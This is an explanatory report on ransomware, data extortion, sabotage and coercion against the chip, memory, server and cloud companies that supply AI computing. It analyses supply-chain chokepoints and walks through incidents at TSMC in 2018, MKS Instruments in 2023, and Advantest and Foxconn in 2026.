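# Attacks on the AI supply chain: ransomware, sabotage and coercion against chip, cloud and training providers

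## How AI computing is supplied, and where it can be stopped

The AI supply chain is the series of companies that produce the computing power developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. It begins with the makers of chip-printing machines and continues through chip factories, memory makers, packaging and testing plants, server assemblers and data centres. Criminals, insiders and governments have attacked or obstructed these companies by encrypting files for ransom, stealing data, damaging equipment and cutting off deliveries. The harm can spread well beyond the victim because only one or two companies can carry out some steps. A supplier or site that many buyers need and cannot quickly replace is a chokepoint.

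The central product is the accelerator, a processor that performs the vast number of parallel calculations AI models require. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a useful example because it passes through most of the supply chain's chokepoints on its way to a customer.

### From lithography machine to training run

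A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuit patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, according to Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg. Estimates of ASML's share of all lithography machines, including older kinds, differ: JPMorgan puts it at 94 per cent for 2025, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, while Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives about 83 per cent. ASML's competitors, chiefly Nikon and Canon of Japan, sell machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology that still prints most layers of an advanced chip but does not replace EUV for the finest ones.

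ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025. A standard system costs about $200 million. The Business Times reports that customers have claimed nearly all of the output through 2027. The next version, High-NA, prints features about 40 per cent smaller, costs around $400 million and takes more than a year to deliver, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check*. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand would probably exceed ASML's supply in both 2027 and 2028.

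ASML in turn depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and one of them, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, is the sole source of its optical modules. The blog longform.social quotes the report's warning that if Zeiss cannot maintain or expand its capacity, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business". Chipmakers also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect material on the wafer. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA next after ASML.

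The machines go to a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the Blackwell chips. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design, and its customers include Nvidia and Apple. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75 per cent of the foundry market, Samsung 6.4 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC 5 per cent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC at 72.5 per cent for the previous quarter. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC's full-year share rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025. These figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the chips that matter most for AI.

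TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought out 2-nanometre-generation chips in early 2026, before TSMC did. (The nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing process; a smaller number means a newer one.) But Counterpoint Research judges that Samsung still has to raise its yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, before it can win many advanced orders. Nvidia would also have to rework and retest a chip's design to move it to another foundry, because each foundry's process has its own rules. This commonly takes more than a year.

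An accelerator is of little use without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives the South Korean company SK hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent. All three meet Nvidia's standard for HBM4, the newest generation, according to remarks by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, reported in June 2026 in 김's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*. The article adds that Micron has far less production capacity than the two Korean companies.

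Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS, which mounts the chips side by side on a layer of fine wiring, so a stoppage at TSMC could halt both chip fabrication and packaging. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* lists the CoWoS-L variant as the leading technology, with Intel's EMIB-T and packaging on large rectangular panels as emerging alternatives. Test plants then sort working units from faulty ones, largely on machines from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. The Taiwanese company ASE is a major provider of both packaging and testing.

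Nvidia designs its chips but owns no fab. Gizmodo puts its share of the AI GPU market at 90 per cent, a figure that excludes other accelerators such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Purchases of HBM give an indirect measure that covers both kinds of chip. The market tracker TrendForce estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM demand fell from 66 per cent in 2025 to 58 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026). An analyst at KB Securities expects Nvidia's share to be 38 per cent in 2027, with Google at 37 per cent and AMD at 13 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. The steep drop from 58 to 38 per cent may partly reflect the change of forecaster.

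Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble accelerators into servers and racks. Many of the racks go to cloud providers, which rent out computing by the hour. Amazon had 28 per cent of the cloud market in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21 per cent and Google 14 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group data in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows their combined share rising by about a percentage point a year, to 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67 per cent, but possibly for a more narrowly defined market, so the difference is weak evidence of a jump. These shares cover cloud services in general, and specialists such as CoreWeave, which now takes in more than $1.5 billion a quarter, matter more in AI computing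 than the shares suggest.

A cloud provider divides each of its regions into availability zones, each consisting of one or more data centres with power, cooling and networking separate from those of the other zones. This separation can confine a fire to one zone. The provider manages machines, storage and encryption keys through a control plane, the software and accounts that govern them, so an intruder with the right control-plane account may be able to delete machines in every zone.

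The supply chain ends with the training run, which produces an AI model and often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which an interrupted run can restart. If a run halts suddenly, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time the cluster sits idle.

Training also depends on outside software, so attackers can reach developers through suppliers they trust. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models. The attackers publicly released a malicious package under the name of a genuine PyTorch component. The standard installer gave the malicious package priority over the genuine one, and the attackers' code collected user names, system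 files and other data from the machines it ran on.

The table shows where buyers have alternatives. The timings in its last column are rough judgements based on how buyers use each product; nobody has measured them.

| Step | Adequate suppliers in 2026 | How soon a stoppage would reach AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML only | Months to years: machines already in fabs go on printing |
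| Leading-edge chips | TSMC; Samsung and Intel in part | Weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Weeks |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; Intel emerging | Weeks |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Months: fabs can go on making existing designs |
| Server assembly | Several | Weeks |
| Cloud computing | Several | At once |

The suppliers at the top of the table are the hardest to replace, but a stoppage there would take the longest to have an effect. If ASML shipped nothing for a month, fabs would receive about four fewer EUV machines, but chip output would hardly change that month as long as spare parts and servicing continued. A cloud customer would notice an outage within seconds, but might move to another provider in days or weeks if one had spare capacity.

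### Why market share is a poor measure of exposure

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. For HBM in the second quarter of 2026 the calculation is:

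50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

The index can only be given as about 3,900 because the rounded shares add up to 101. American competition authorities classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, here about 2.6.

A year earlier the HBM shares were 64, 21 and 15 per cent and the index stood at 4,762, so concentration fell noticeably, but that did not necessarily make buyers safer. If SK hynix stopped production, its two qualified competitors would have very little to sell its customers. Samsung has in effect sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and long-term contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025) reported in November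 that makers of DRAM, the type of memory chip used to build HBM, had already almost used up their inventories.

The index does not measure substitution time, which is how long buyers need to replace a lost supplier with another of adequate quality and volume. For example, imagine one company that makes power cables for servers and another that makes precision mirrors. Each has 40 per cent of its market and faces three rivals with 20 per cent each, so both markets score 2,800 on the index. Each company sells 400 units a week, and its buyers keep three weeks' worth, 1,200 units, in stock. Buyers can replace the cable maker in one week and the mirror maker in two years.

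If fire destroys both factories, the cable buyers draw 400 units from stock, switch supplier and lose nothing. The mirror buyers run out after three weeks and then go without 400 mirrors a week for the remaining 101 weeks, a shortfall of 40,400. If malware instead stops both factories for two weeks, stocks cover the gap in both cases, and the two-year substitution time has no effect.

A shortage generally begins when stocks run out and ends when the victim recovers or buyers find a replacement, whichever comes first. The time needed to find a replacement therefore limits how long the shortage can last, and within that limit its length depends on how long the victim stays down. Stocks work well against short stoppages of physical goods, but they don't help with cloud computing because processor time can't be stored.

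The index also treats competitors as independent, which in this industry they often are not. Nvidia's falling share of HBM demand makes the accelerator market less concentrated, but TrendForce attributes the full order books for TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes to both GPUs and custom accelerators. A developer that switches from Nvidia to Google's TPU therefore still depends on TSMC. Samsung is a possible alternative. In July 2026 it signed a memorandum covering memory and chip manufacture with Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for other companies. The Korea Times puts the expected value above $200 billion over five years, but the memorandum is still some way from working production lines.

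### What concentration does for attackers and defenders

Extortionists look for victims that lose a lot of money each day they are shut down. TSMC's revenue of about $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 comes to roughly $440 million a day. A stoppage would delay much of that income rather than destroy it, but a ransom of tens of millions could still look cheap to a board. The victim's customers also lose money and may press for a quick settlement. A large supplier also holds many other companies' secrets. Nvidia and Apple both entrust designs to TSMC, so one theft could yield material from several firms, including competitors.

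Concentration also helps defenders. A dominant supplier can afford specialist staff, round-the-clock monitoring and rehearsed recovery plans that a small one cannot, and it may have fewer sites to guard. In a hypothetical market, ten small suppliers each provide a tenth of a product, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of an attack that shuts it for a month. Buyers lose, on average, a twentieth of a month's supply per year. If a single, better-protected company with a yearly risk of 1 per cent replaces the ten, the average loss falls to a hundredth of a month's supply, but a successful attack cuts off the whole supply for a month. Few buyers could cope with that, though they can usually manage for a month with a tenth less supply.

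Spreading AI computing across many small suppliers gives less protection if they all run the same vulnerable software, because one piece of malware could then shut down several of them at once. Relying on one well-defended giant also has a limit, since a company's security spending does little to protect it against war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point to Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production, as a place where rising tensions could have extensive consequences.

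### Kinds of attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data or systems so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The attacker therefore has a commercial reason to make recovery possible. In principle, the victim can undo the damage with the attacker's key or its own backups, but it cannot get back the days of lost production.

In data extortion, the attacker copies information and demands money not to publish it. The harm from a leak is permanent, because a company cannot make a competitor forget a chip design. Paying does not remove the risk, since the victim gets only a criminal's promise to delete the copies. Many gangs now practise double extortion, in which they encrypt a victim's systems and also threaten to publish data stolen from them. Good backups let the victim restore its systems but do not stop the gang from publishing the data.

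Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, data or a process, whether or not anyone makes a demand. A saboteur may be an employee with a grudge, a competitor or a state that wants to slow a rival, and may not care whether the victim recovers. How easily the victim can recover depends on what was damaged. Engineers can restart a training run from a checkpoint within hours, but a chipmaker must scrap a ruined wafer, and a wrecked lithography machine could take more than a year to replace.

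Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to make a company or government change what it does. A coercer usually prefers harm that it can stop, such as a suspended export licence, because the offer to stop gives the target a reason to comply. It must also make its demand known, while a saboteur can stay silent and hope that the victim blames an accident. The categories overlap, since a threat of sabotage can be a means of coercion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another with such threats, which range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

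Security specialists classify the resulting harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that nobody makes unauthorised changes to data, software or equipment. Availability means that systems work when users need them. Ransomware attacks availability, data extortion attacks confidentiality, and sabotage can attack availability or integrity.

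Loss of integrity can be the hardest of these to notice, whereas a stopped fab is obvious within minutes. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories describe attackers who would rather slow an AI system, flood it with false alarms or lower its accuracy than shut it down. If someone corrupts a training run in its second week and the developers don't find out until the eighth, the checkpoints saved in between may also be corrupted, and the team may have to go back to the second week to find a copy it can trust.

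## TSMC in 2018 and MKS Instruments in 2023: malware that stopped chip production

On the evening of Friday 3 August 2018, malware began disabling production machines in TSMC's Taiwanese factories. The company needed three days to get them all working again and put the damage at about 2 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The malware arrived inside a machine the company had bought, and nobody appears to have targeted TSMC.

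### How the worm got in and why it spread

Chen reported in the Taipei Times that the malware was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. WannaCry had spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It encrypted files and displayed a demand for payment. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but an infected machine could still spread the worm to unpatched computers on the same network.

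Chip factories have many computers of this kind because Windows machines control much of the wafer-processing equipment, which the industry calls "tools". TSMC's rules required staff to scan a new tool in isolation before connecting it to the company's private network, but they connected one without doing so first. That tool already carried the worm, which then infected others, including some at other plants.

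The private network should have contained the infection, but TSMC conceded in its annual report for 2018 that its firewall controls "did not effectively prevent" the malware from spreading. The tools were also vulnerable. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said it was hard to keep all the company's Windows 7 machines patched, because each update needs the equipment supplier's cooperation and can only take place while the tool is idle.

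Wei denied rumours of a targeted attack, an insider or a planted USB drive. He said that TSMC had received no ransom demand and that the worm had encrypted none of its data; the harm came from malfunctioning tools. Most of this evidence comes from TSMC itself, but it fits the other facts, since a 15-month-old worm that could infect any unpatched computer would be an odd choice for a planned attack on the world's largest contract chipmaker. Wei did not name the infected tool or its supplier.

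### What three days cost TSMC

TSMC (2018) reported that it had recovered about 80 per cent of the affected tools by two o'clock on Sunday afternoon, less than two days after the outbreak. It recovered the rest by Monday 6 August. The factories making 7-nanometre chips, then its most advanced, took longest.

On the Sunday, TSMC estimated that the outbreak would reduce third-quarter revenue by about 3 per cent, or roughly $255 million. The next day it lowered the estimate to 2 per cent, which Chen converts to between $169 million and $171 million. TSMC also recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million ($85 million) in its accounts for the extra cost of the incident, which is separate from the $170 million in revenue that would be delayed or lost.

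Most of the affected sales were delayed rather than lost. In October, TSMC (2018) reported that it had made up about 75 per cent of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. If the 2 per cent describes the disruption before this recovery, only about $42 million of sales were delayed past the end of September. TSMC's wording could also mean that 2 per cent remained afterwards, but the original disruption would then have been 8 per cent of the quarter's revenue, or more than seven days' sales, which is hard to reconcile with a three-day outage. Revenue for the quarter was $8.49 billion, within TSMC's pre-outbreak forecast of $8.45 billion to $8.55 billion.

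TSMC bore the cost itself. Lora Ho, its chief financial officer, said insurers only sold cover for the theft of customers' personal data. She also said the late shipments would not trigger contract penalties.

In January 2019 TSMC discovered that a substandard batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuit patterns, had contaminated wafers at one of its fabs. The company booked a loss of NT$3,400 million from the accident, about 30 per cent more than from the 2018 worm.

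### Security standards for new equipment, and the problem of old tools

After the outbreak, TSMC introduced an automated system to stop staff from installing unprotected tools and strengthened the firewalls between tools and between fabs. It also helped write industry-wide rules for fab equipment. The trade association SEMI published two standards, E187 and E188, and says that Leon Chang of TSMC and Ares Cho of ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute, led the group that wrote E187.

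E187, published in January 2022, sets minimum security requirements for the computers inside fab equipment, covering operating systems, network security, protection of the individual computer, and monitoring. Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance* lists 12 core requirements, including managing patches, controlling access and keeping logs. E188 is a specification for "malware free equipment integration", so it addresses the point at which a tool joins the factory's systems, which is where TSMC's staff skipped the scan.

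E187 covers only computers running Windows or Linux (SEMI, 2022). It excludes programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate equipment such as valves and pumps, and the supervisory systems that oversee those controllers.

The standards have force mainly when chipmakers write them into purchase contracts, and it is unclear how many do. Most visible signs of adoption come from suppliers and from SEMI itself. Industry EMEA, drawing on a vendor's announcement, reports that Antaira's industrial network switches have E187 certification. In 2023 a SEMI group that included TSMC's head of information security proposed a similar set of minimum requirements for the whole factory, according to DIGITIMES's *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment*. In August 2025, three and a half years after E187 was published, SEMI and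 an industry consortium issued a guide to complying with it, which suggests that suppliers still needed help.

Better rules for new equipment do little to protect the tools already in fabs, many of which stay in use long after their software is out of date. SEMI describes E187 as procurement requirements for new equipment and treats legacy software as a separate issue. Microsoft ended general support for Windows 7 in January 2020, so a tool that still runs it may have no new patches to install. If a patch exists, the supplier has to check that it won't disturb the tool's control software, and the fab has to stop the tool to install the patch and then test it again. Managers who postpone this work avoid the immediate loss of production but risk malware stopping the tool later.

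A later SEMI standard, E191, may help with these older machines by specifying how a computer reports its operating system, version and build number. A fab that knows which tools run outdated software can at least put them behind stricter firewalls.

### MKS Instruments: weeks of disruption at a parts supplier

The American company MKS Instruments makes components for chipmaking machines, including vacuum instruments and lasers. On 3 February 2023 it discovered a ransomware attack. Manufacturing Dive reported that the attackers had encrypted business and manufacturing systems, and that MKS suspended operations at some of its sites.

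The attack disrupted order processing, shipping and customer service in two divisions, Vacuum Solutions and Photonics Solutions. It did not affect the Materials Solutions division, according to MKS Instruments' *MKS Reschedules Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2022 Earnings Call* (2023). One possible reason is that MKS had acquired Atotech, the chemicals company at the core of that division, only six months earlier and may not yet have connected the two companies' computer systems.

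MKS took much longer to recover than TSMC. On 27 February, more than three weeks after the discovery, it still expected to need "the coming weeks" to restore manufacturing and service. It announced on 3 May that it had restored its global operations.

Before the attack MKS had expected revenue of about $1 billion for the first quarter. MKS Instruments' *Form 8-K* (2023) put the likely damage at no less than $200 million, and MKS Instruments (2023) reported actual revenue of $794 million. To express the shortfall in days, divide it by normal daily sales:

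$1,000 million ÷ 90 days = $11.1 million a day

$206 million ÷ $11.1 million = 18.5 days

The attack therefore cost MKS about as much revenue as a complete halt of 18 or 19 days, though the actual disruption was partial and lasted longer. Sales to the semiconductor industry fell most, by 39 per cent, from $503 million in the previous quarter to $309 million. Sales in each of the company's other two markets fell by about 17 per cent. The attack did not cause all of the decline, since MKS had already expected lower revenue than in the previous quarter.

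Consultants, lawyers, system restoration and security improvements cost MKS $7 million in the quarter, after recoveries. That is about 3 per cent of the revenue shortfall. The main cost of ransomware to a manufacturer is usually the production lost while its systems are down.

### Delayed sales and lost sales

A sale is delayed if the customer waits for the product, and lost if the customer cancels, buys elsewhere or no longer needs it. Both reduce revenue in the quarter of the attack, but the supplier recovers the revenue from a delayed sale in a later quarter.

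To clear a backlog, a supplier must produce faster than normal. At 10 per cent above its usual rate, it recovers one day's output every ten days, so a backlog of 18.5 days takes 185 days to clear. MKS told investors that it expected to recover most of the missing revenue by the end of June. To recover all of it in the 91 days of the second quarter, MKS would have had to ship about 20 per cent above its normal rate. TSMC had a much smaller backlog and could make up three-quarters of it, about 1.4 days' output, in the remaining eight weeks of the quarter by running 2.5 per cent faster.

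MKS forecast second-quarter revenue of $980 million, plus or minus $50 million. If that included the whole $206 million of missing revenue as late deliveries, ordinary sales would have been $774 million, far below the $1 billion expected before the attack. MKS warned of weak demand, which may explain part of the gap. The forecast is not enough to determine how much of the missing revenue was only delayed, and some of it may have been lost permanently.

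### How far the harm spread

In mid-February 2023 Applied Materials, one of the largest chip equipment makers, forecast sales of about $6.4 billion for its next quarter, after subtracting $250 million for a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier it did not name. The Record's *Semiconductor industry giant says ransomware attack on supplier will cost it* reported that several industry analysts identified the supplier as MKS, and that Applied did not respond to a request for confirmation. BNN Bloomberg made the same link from the timing and noted that MKS supplied Applied. MKS was very likely the supplier, but this is an inference.

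If it is right, one customer expected to lose more revenue than MKS lost across all its customers. A missing part can delay a machine that sells for many times the part's price. Adding the two figures would count some revenue twice, because the price of Applied's machines includes the parts it buys from MKS.

Measured in days, however, the harm shrank as it moved down the chain. The table compares each company's shortfall with its normal daily sales.

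| Company and period | Normal sales per day | Shortfall | Equivalent days of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, July to September 2018 | $92 million | $170 million (estimate) | 1.8 |
| MKS, January to March 2023 | $11 million | $206 million | 18.5 |
| Applied Materials, February to April 2023 | $73 million | $250 million (forecast) | 3.4 |

Stocks of parts are one likely reason for the difference between MKS and Applied. A shortage begins only once stocks run out, so for a customer with no other supplier:

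days of output lost = days of outage − days of stock (or zero, if the stock lasts longer)

If a parts maker shuts down for 30 days, a machine builder with 20 days' worth of its parts in stock loses 10 days of output. A chipmaker that can wait 14 days for its next machine then loses nothing. Each buffer absorbs part of the outage, so even a long stoppage may have no effect beyond a step or two down the supply chain.

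The effect is smaller still if the supplier can keep shipping some parts. If it meets 40 per cent of its orders, the machine builder needs to take only the other 60 per cent from stock. Twenty days' worth of parts then lasts 33 days, so the builder loses no output during the 30-day outage.

A machine needs all its parts, so production stops when the first missing part runs out. A builder with 20 days' stock of most components but 5 days' stock of one vacuum gauge stops after 5 days if it can't get more gauges. Stocks also take time to rebuild. If an outage uses up 15 days' stock and the supplier can then produce 10 per cent more than normal, the customer needs 150 days to restore its reserve. A second attack during that time would do more harm than the first.

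Applied has not published the inventory figures needed to test this explanation. Its loss, measured in days, would also be smaller if only some of its machines used the affected parts. Applied's revenue was ultimately at the high end of its forecast range, according to Jotup's *Applied Materials Announces Second Quarter 2023 Results*. The profit figures there imply sales of about $6.63 billion, roughly $230 million above the middle of the range. Applied may have obtained the missing parts sooner than it feared, or better supplies of other components may have made up for the shortage.

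Chip production probably suffered little, because the machines already in the fabs of Applied's customers kept running. Repairs may have suffered more, since MKS's service revenue fell from $120 million to $82 million in the quarter of the attack.

### Advantest in 2026: production continued, but data was stolen

A more recent attack on an equipment maker caused much less disruption. Advantest, the Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, noticed unusual activity on its network on 15 February 2026. Advantest (2026) announced four days later that it had isolated the affected systems and that an intruder appeared to have deployed ransomware.

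The attack reached a "limited portion" of Advantest's systems, according to its *IT System Incident Update* (4 March 2026). Advantest took other systems offline as a precaution. It acknowledged that this might cause difficulties for customers and suppliers, and said it had arranged workarounds for them. It also said that production, shipping and customer support had continued, and that it expected no material effect on its results for the financial year ending that month.

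This account comes from Advantest, which did not say which systems the attackers had encrypted, how they had got in or whether they had demanded money. No ransomware group had claimed the attack by 23 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Leading Semiconductor Supplier Advantest Hit by Ransomware Attack*. SecurityWeek pointed out that the attackers might not have named Advantest publicly because they still hoped to be paid. Advantest may have fared better than MKS because it isolated its systems promptly, but MKS also said that it had acted immediately. The attackers may instead have reached less important machines at Advantest.

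In March, Advantest was still investigating what the attackers might have copied and had seen no sign that anyone had published the data. *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 7 October, nearly eight months after the company detected the intrusion, that Advantest was telling individuals that hackers had stolen their personal information. The data may include American Social Security numbers, passport numbers, and medical and financial details, according to *アドバンテスト、2月のランサムウェアによるサイバー攻撃で個人情報漏洩の恐れ* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site.

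The security company Sophos found that attackers both stole and encrypted data in more than half of the ransomware incidents its emergency team handled, according to Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026). MKS also warned in 2023 that its attackers might have taken Social Security numbers, bank details and health records. Even a company that keeps its factories running during an attack can have to tell employees months later that criminals copied their passport numbers.

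## Foxconn in 2026: two extortion attempts against a maker of AI servers

In 2026 two groups tried to extort Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and AI servers. In May a cyberattack stopped production at its Wisconsin site for days, and a group called Nitrogen claimed to have stolen 8 terabytes of files. In late November a group called WhiteArmor, which had not interrupted Foxconn's work, demanded $15 million to keep a much smaller collection of data private.

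### May: production stops in Wisconsin

The disruption at Foxconn's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, began at about 3.30 a.m. on Friday 1 May, when the night shift stopped production and went home. Employees described the following days in TMJ4's *Network outage halts production, impacting workers at Foxconn’s Mount Pleasant campus* (2026). Foxconn emailed staff about an "IT network problem", closed production until Sunday, and then kept postponing the restart. On Monday it turned workers away in the car park. One assembly operator said the shutdown covered "all shifts, all production, all buildings".

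Another worker said the time clocks were down, the computers were off and staff had orders not to log in, according to DysruptionHub's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack after Wisconsin production outage* (2026). A security guard also told employees to disconnect their phones from the Wi-Fi. Managers may have suspected an intruder from the start, since an ordinary network fault would be little reason to keep staff off their computers.

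On 7 May Foxconn said that its Wisconsin sites had had a "technical issue" and that plant operations remained stable. On 12 May it said that some of its North American factories had "suffered a cyberattack" and were resuming normal production. Foxconn did not name the factories, but TMJ4 reported that they included the Wisconsin operations. A worker there told the station that the site was "still running pretty slow" and had only just regained access to some internal systems. Foxconn later said that Mount Pleasant had returned to normal, but workers again told TMJ4 that it had not.

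The disruption therefore lasted at least 11 days, compared with three at TSMC in 2018, though some work may have resumed during that time. Foxconn has not published a cost estimate or said how many servers it delivered late. The campus mainly makes televisions and data servers, according to AppleInsider's *Hackers attack Foxconn again, Apple doesn't appear to be at risk*. Foxconn also has plants in Mexico and four other American states, and other companies assemble servers, so customers had alternatives if those plants had spare capacity.

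Criminals had already attacked Foxconn in 2020, when a gang hit its factory in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and demanded $34.5 million, which Foxconn refused to pay, according to WinFuture's *Foxconn wurde von Ransomware getroffen und verweigert Zahlung*. The article also mentions a failed attempt on Foxconn's Wisconsin site, which produced very little at the time. By 2026 that site was making servers, so stopping it could do far more damage.

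### What Nitrogen claimed to have stolen

Nitrogen listed Foxconn on its website on 11 May, the day before Foxconn acknowledged the attack. The group claimed to have more than 11 million files, including "confidential instructions, projects and drawings" from Intel, Apple, Google, Dell and Nvidia, according to CyberScoop's *Major tech manufacturer Foxconn confirms cyberattack hit North American factories*.

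Focus Taiwan reported that Foxconn had confirmed the attack and a temporary disruption to some production lines. Foxconn did not confirm that anyone had stolen data, encrypted its systems or demanded a ransom. Encryption could have caused the shutdown, but the symptoms would have been much the same if Foxconn had switched off its systems to contain an intruder.

Nitrogen published sample images as proof. AppleInsider found that they seemed to include financial documents from Foxconn's Houston plant, circuit-board layouts, and network diagrams related to AMD, Intel and Google projects. It saw no Apple schematics. The samples make some theft likely but don't show how much Nitrogen took. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, told CyberScoop that Nitrogen's recent claims lacked working file lists and relied mostly on older images. She suggested that the group might be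 exaggerating its thefts to get larger ransoms.

Even genuine files might not be very useful to a competitor. Techzine pointed out that Apple and Nvidia have good reason to give a supplier only the designs it needs.

### November: $15 million for data alone

WhiteArmor, which emerged in October, listed Foxconn on its website on 29 November. It demanded $15 million in bitcoin by 19 December and threatened to publish the data if Foxconn did not pay, according to Cybernews' *Foxconn confirms cyberattack as hackers demand $15 million to keep data private*.

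Foxconn acknowledged that attackers had compromised some of its servers and said it had since secured them. It had found no malicious encryption and expected "no material impact" on its finances, according to *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* (Jones, 2026). Foxconn did not say what the attackers had copied.

WhiteArmor's own inventory consists mainly of personnel and administrative records. TechRadar's *Foxconn confirms suffering security breach, says hackers wanted $15 million ransom* (2026) quotes it as listing 205,512 job candidates with Chinese identity numbers, 1,546 employees, 19,734 supplier entries and 751 bidding sessions. Nobody has independently verified these figures. The inventory does not mention the customer drawings that Nitrogen claimed in May, and no public evidence connects the two attacks.

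Reports also differ on the size of the theft. Most give 55 gigabytes, but the website BreachNews read the original listing as 12 gigabytes, according to Infobae. Both versions give 30,120 files. Either amount is less than 1 per cent of what Nitrogen claimed.

The $15 million demand equaled about half an hour of Foxconn's revenue, which was $259 billion in the previous year, or about $710 million a day. WhiteArmor had made a similar comparison earlier in November, when it told the shipping company Maersk that $5 million was "roughly four hours" of operating earnings, according to TechRadar's *Shipping giant Maersk confirms data breach as hackers demand $5 million ransom*. But a company that can easily afford a ransom may still get nothing for paying it. As of early December there was no public sign that Foxconn had paid or that WhiteArmor had released the full collection, and the deadline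 was still two weeks away.

### How a ransomware business divides its work

Many ransomware gangs work like franchises. Developers write the encryption software and run the website and payment system. Affiliates use these tools to attack companies and keep most of the ransom. They often buy access from brokers, who break into networks and sell a way in, such as a stolen password.

Affiliates usually receive 70 to 80 per cent of a ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). If the affiliate's share of a $1 million payment is 80 per cent, the developers receive $200,000 and the affiliate receives $800,000, from which it pays the broker's fee. The founder of a group called The Gentlemen seems to have led a team of affiliates for its competitor Qilin. After a dispute over money, he started his own operation and offered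 affiliates 90 per cent.

This division of labour makes it easy to start a gang. Nitrogen built its tools from the leaked code of an older group, Conti. Sophos' *GOLD SALEM's Warlock operation joins busy ransomware landscape* (2025) describes a gang that asked on a criminal forum for ways to break into common business software, and then for brokers selling access. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 groups named at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

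Gangs pressure their victims through leak sites, usually on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software. They name the victim there, post samples of the stolen data, and start a countdown to publication. The gang that Sophos studied typically allowed 12 to 14 days. It also claimed to have sold the data of 27 of its 60 victims to private buyers, but Sophos thought this was probably exaggerated or invented. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks that gangs claimed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Many of the rest may be real, since companies have little reason to publicise a breach.

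Gangs ask for cryptocurrency because it lets them receive money from abroad without a bank that could block or reverse the transfer. But Bitcoin transfers are public, so specialist companies can trace them and estimate how much victims pay.

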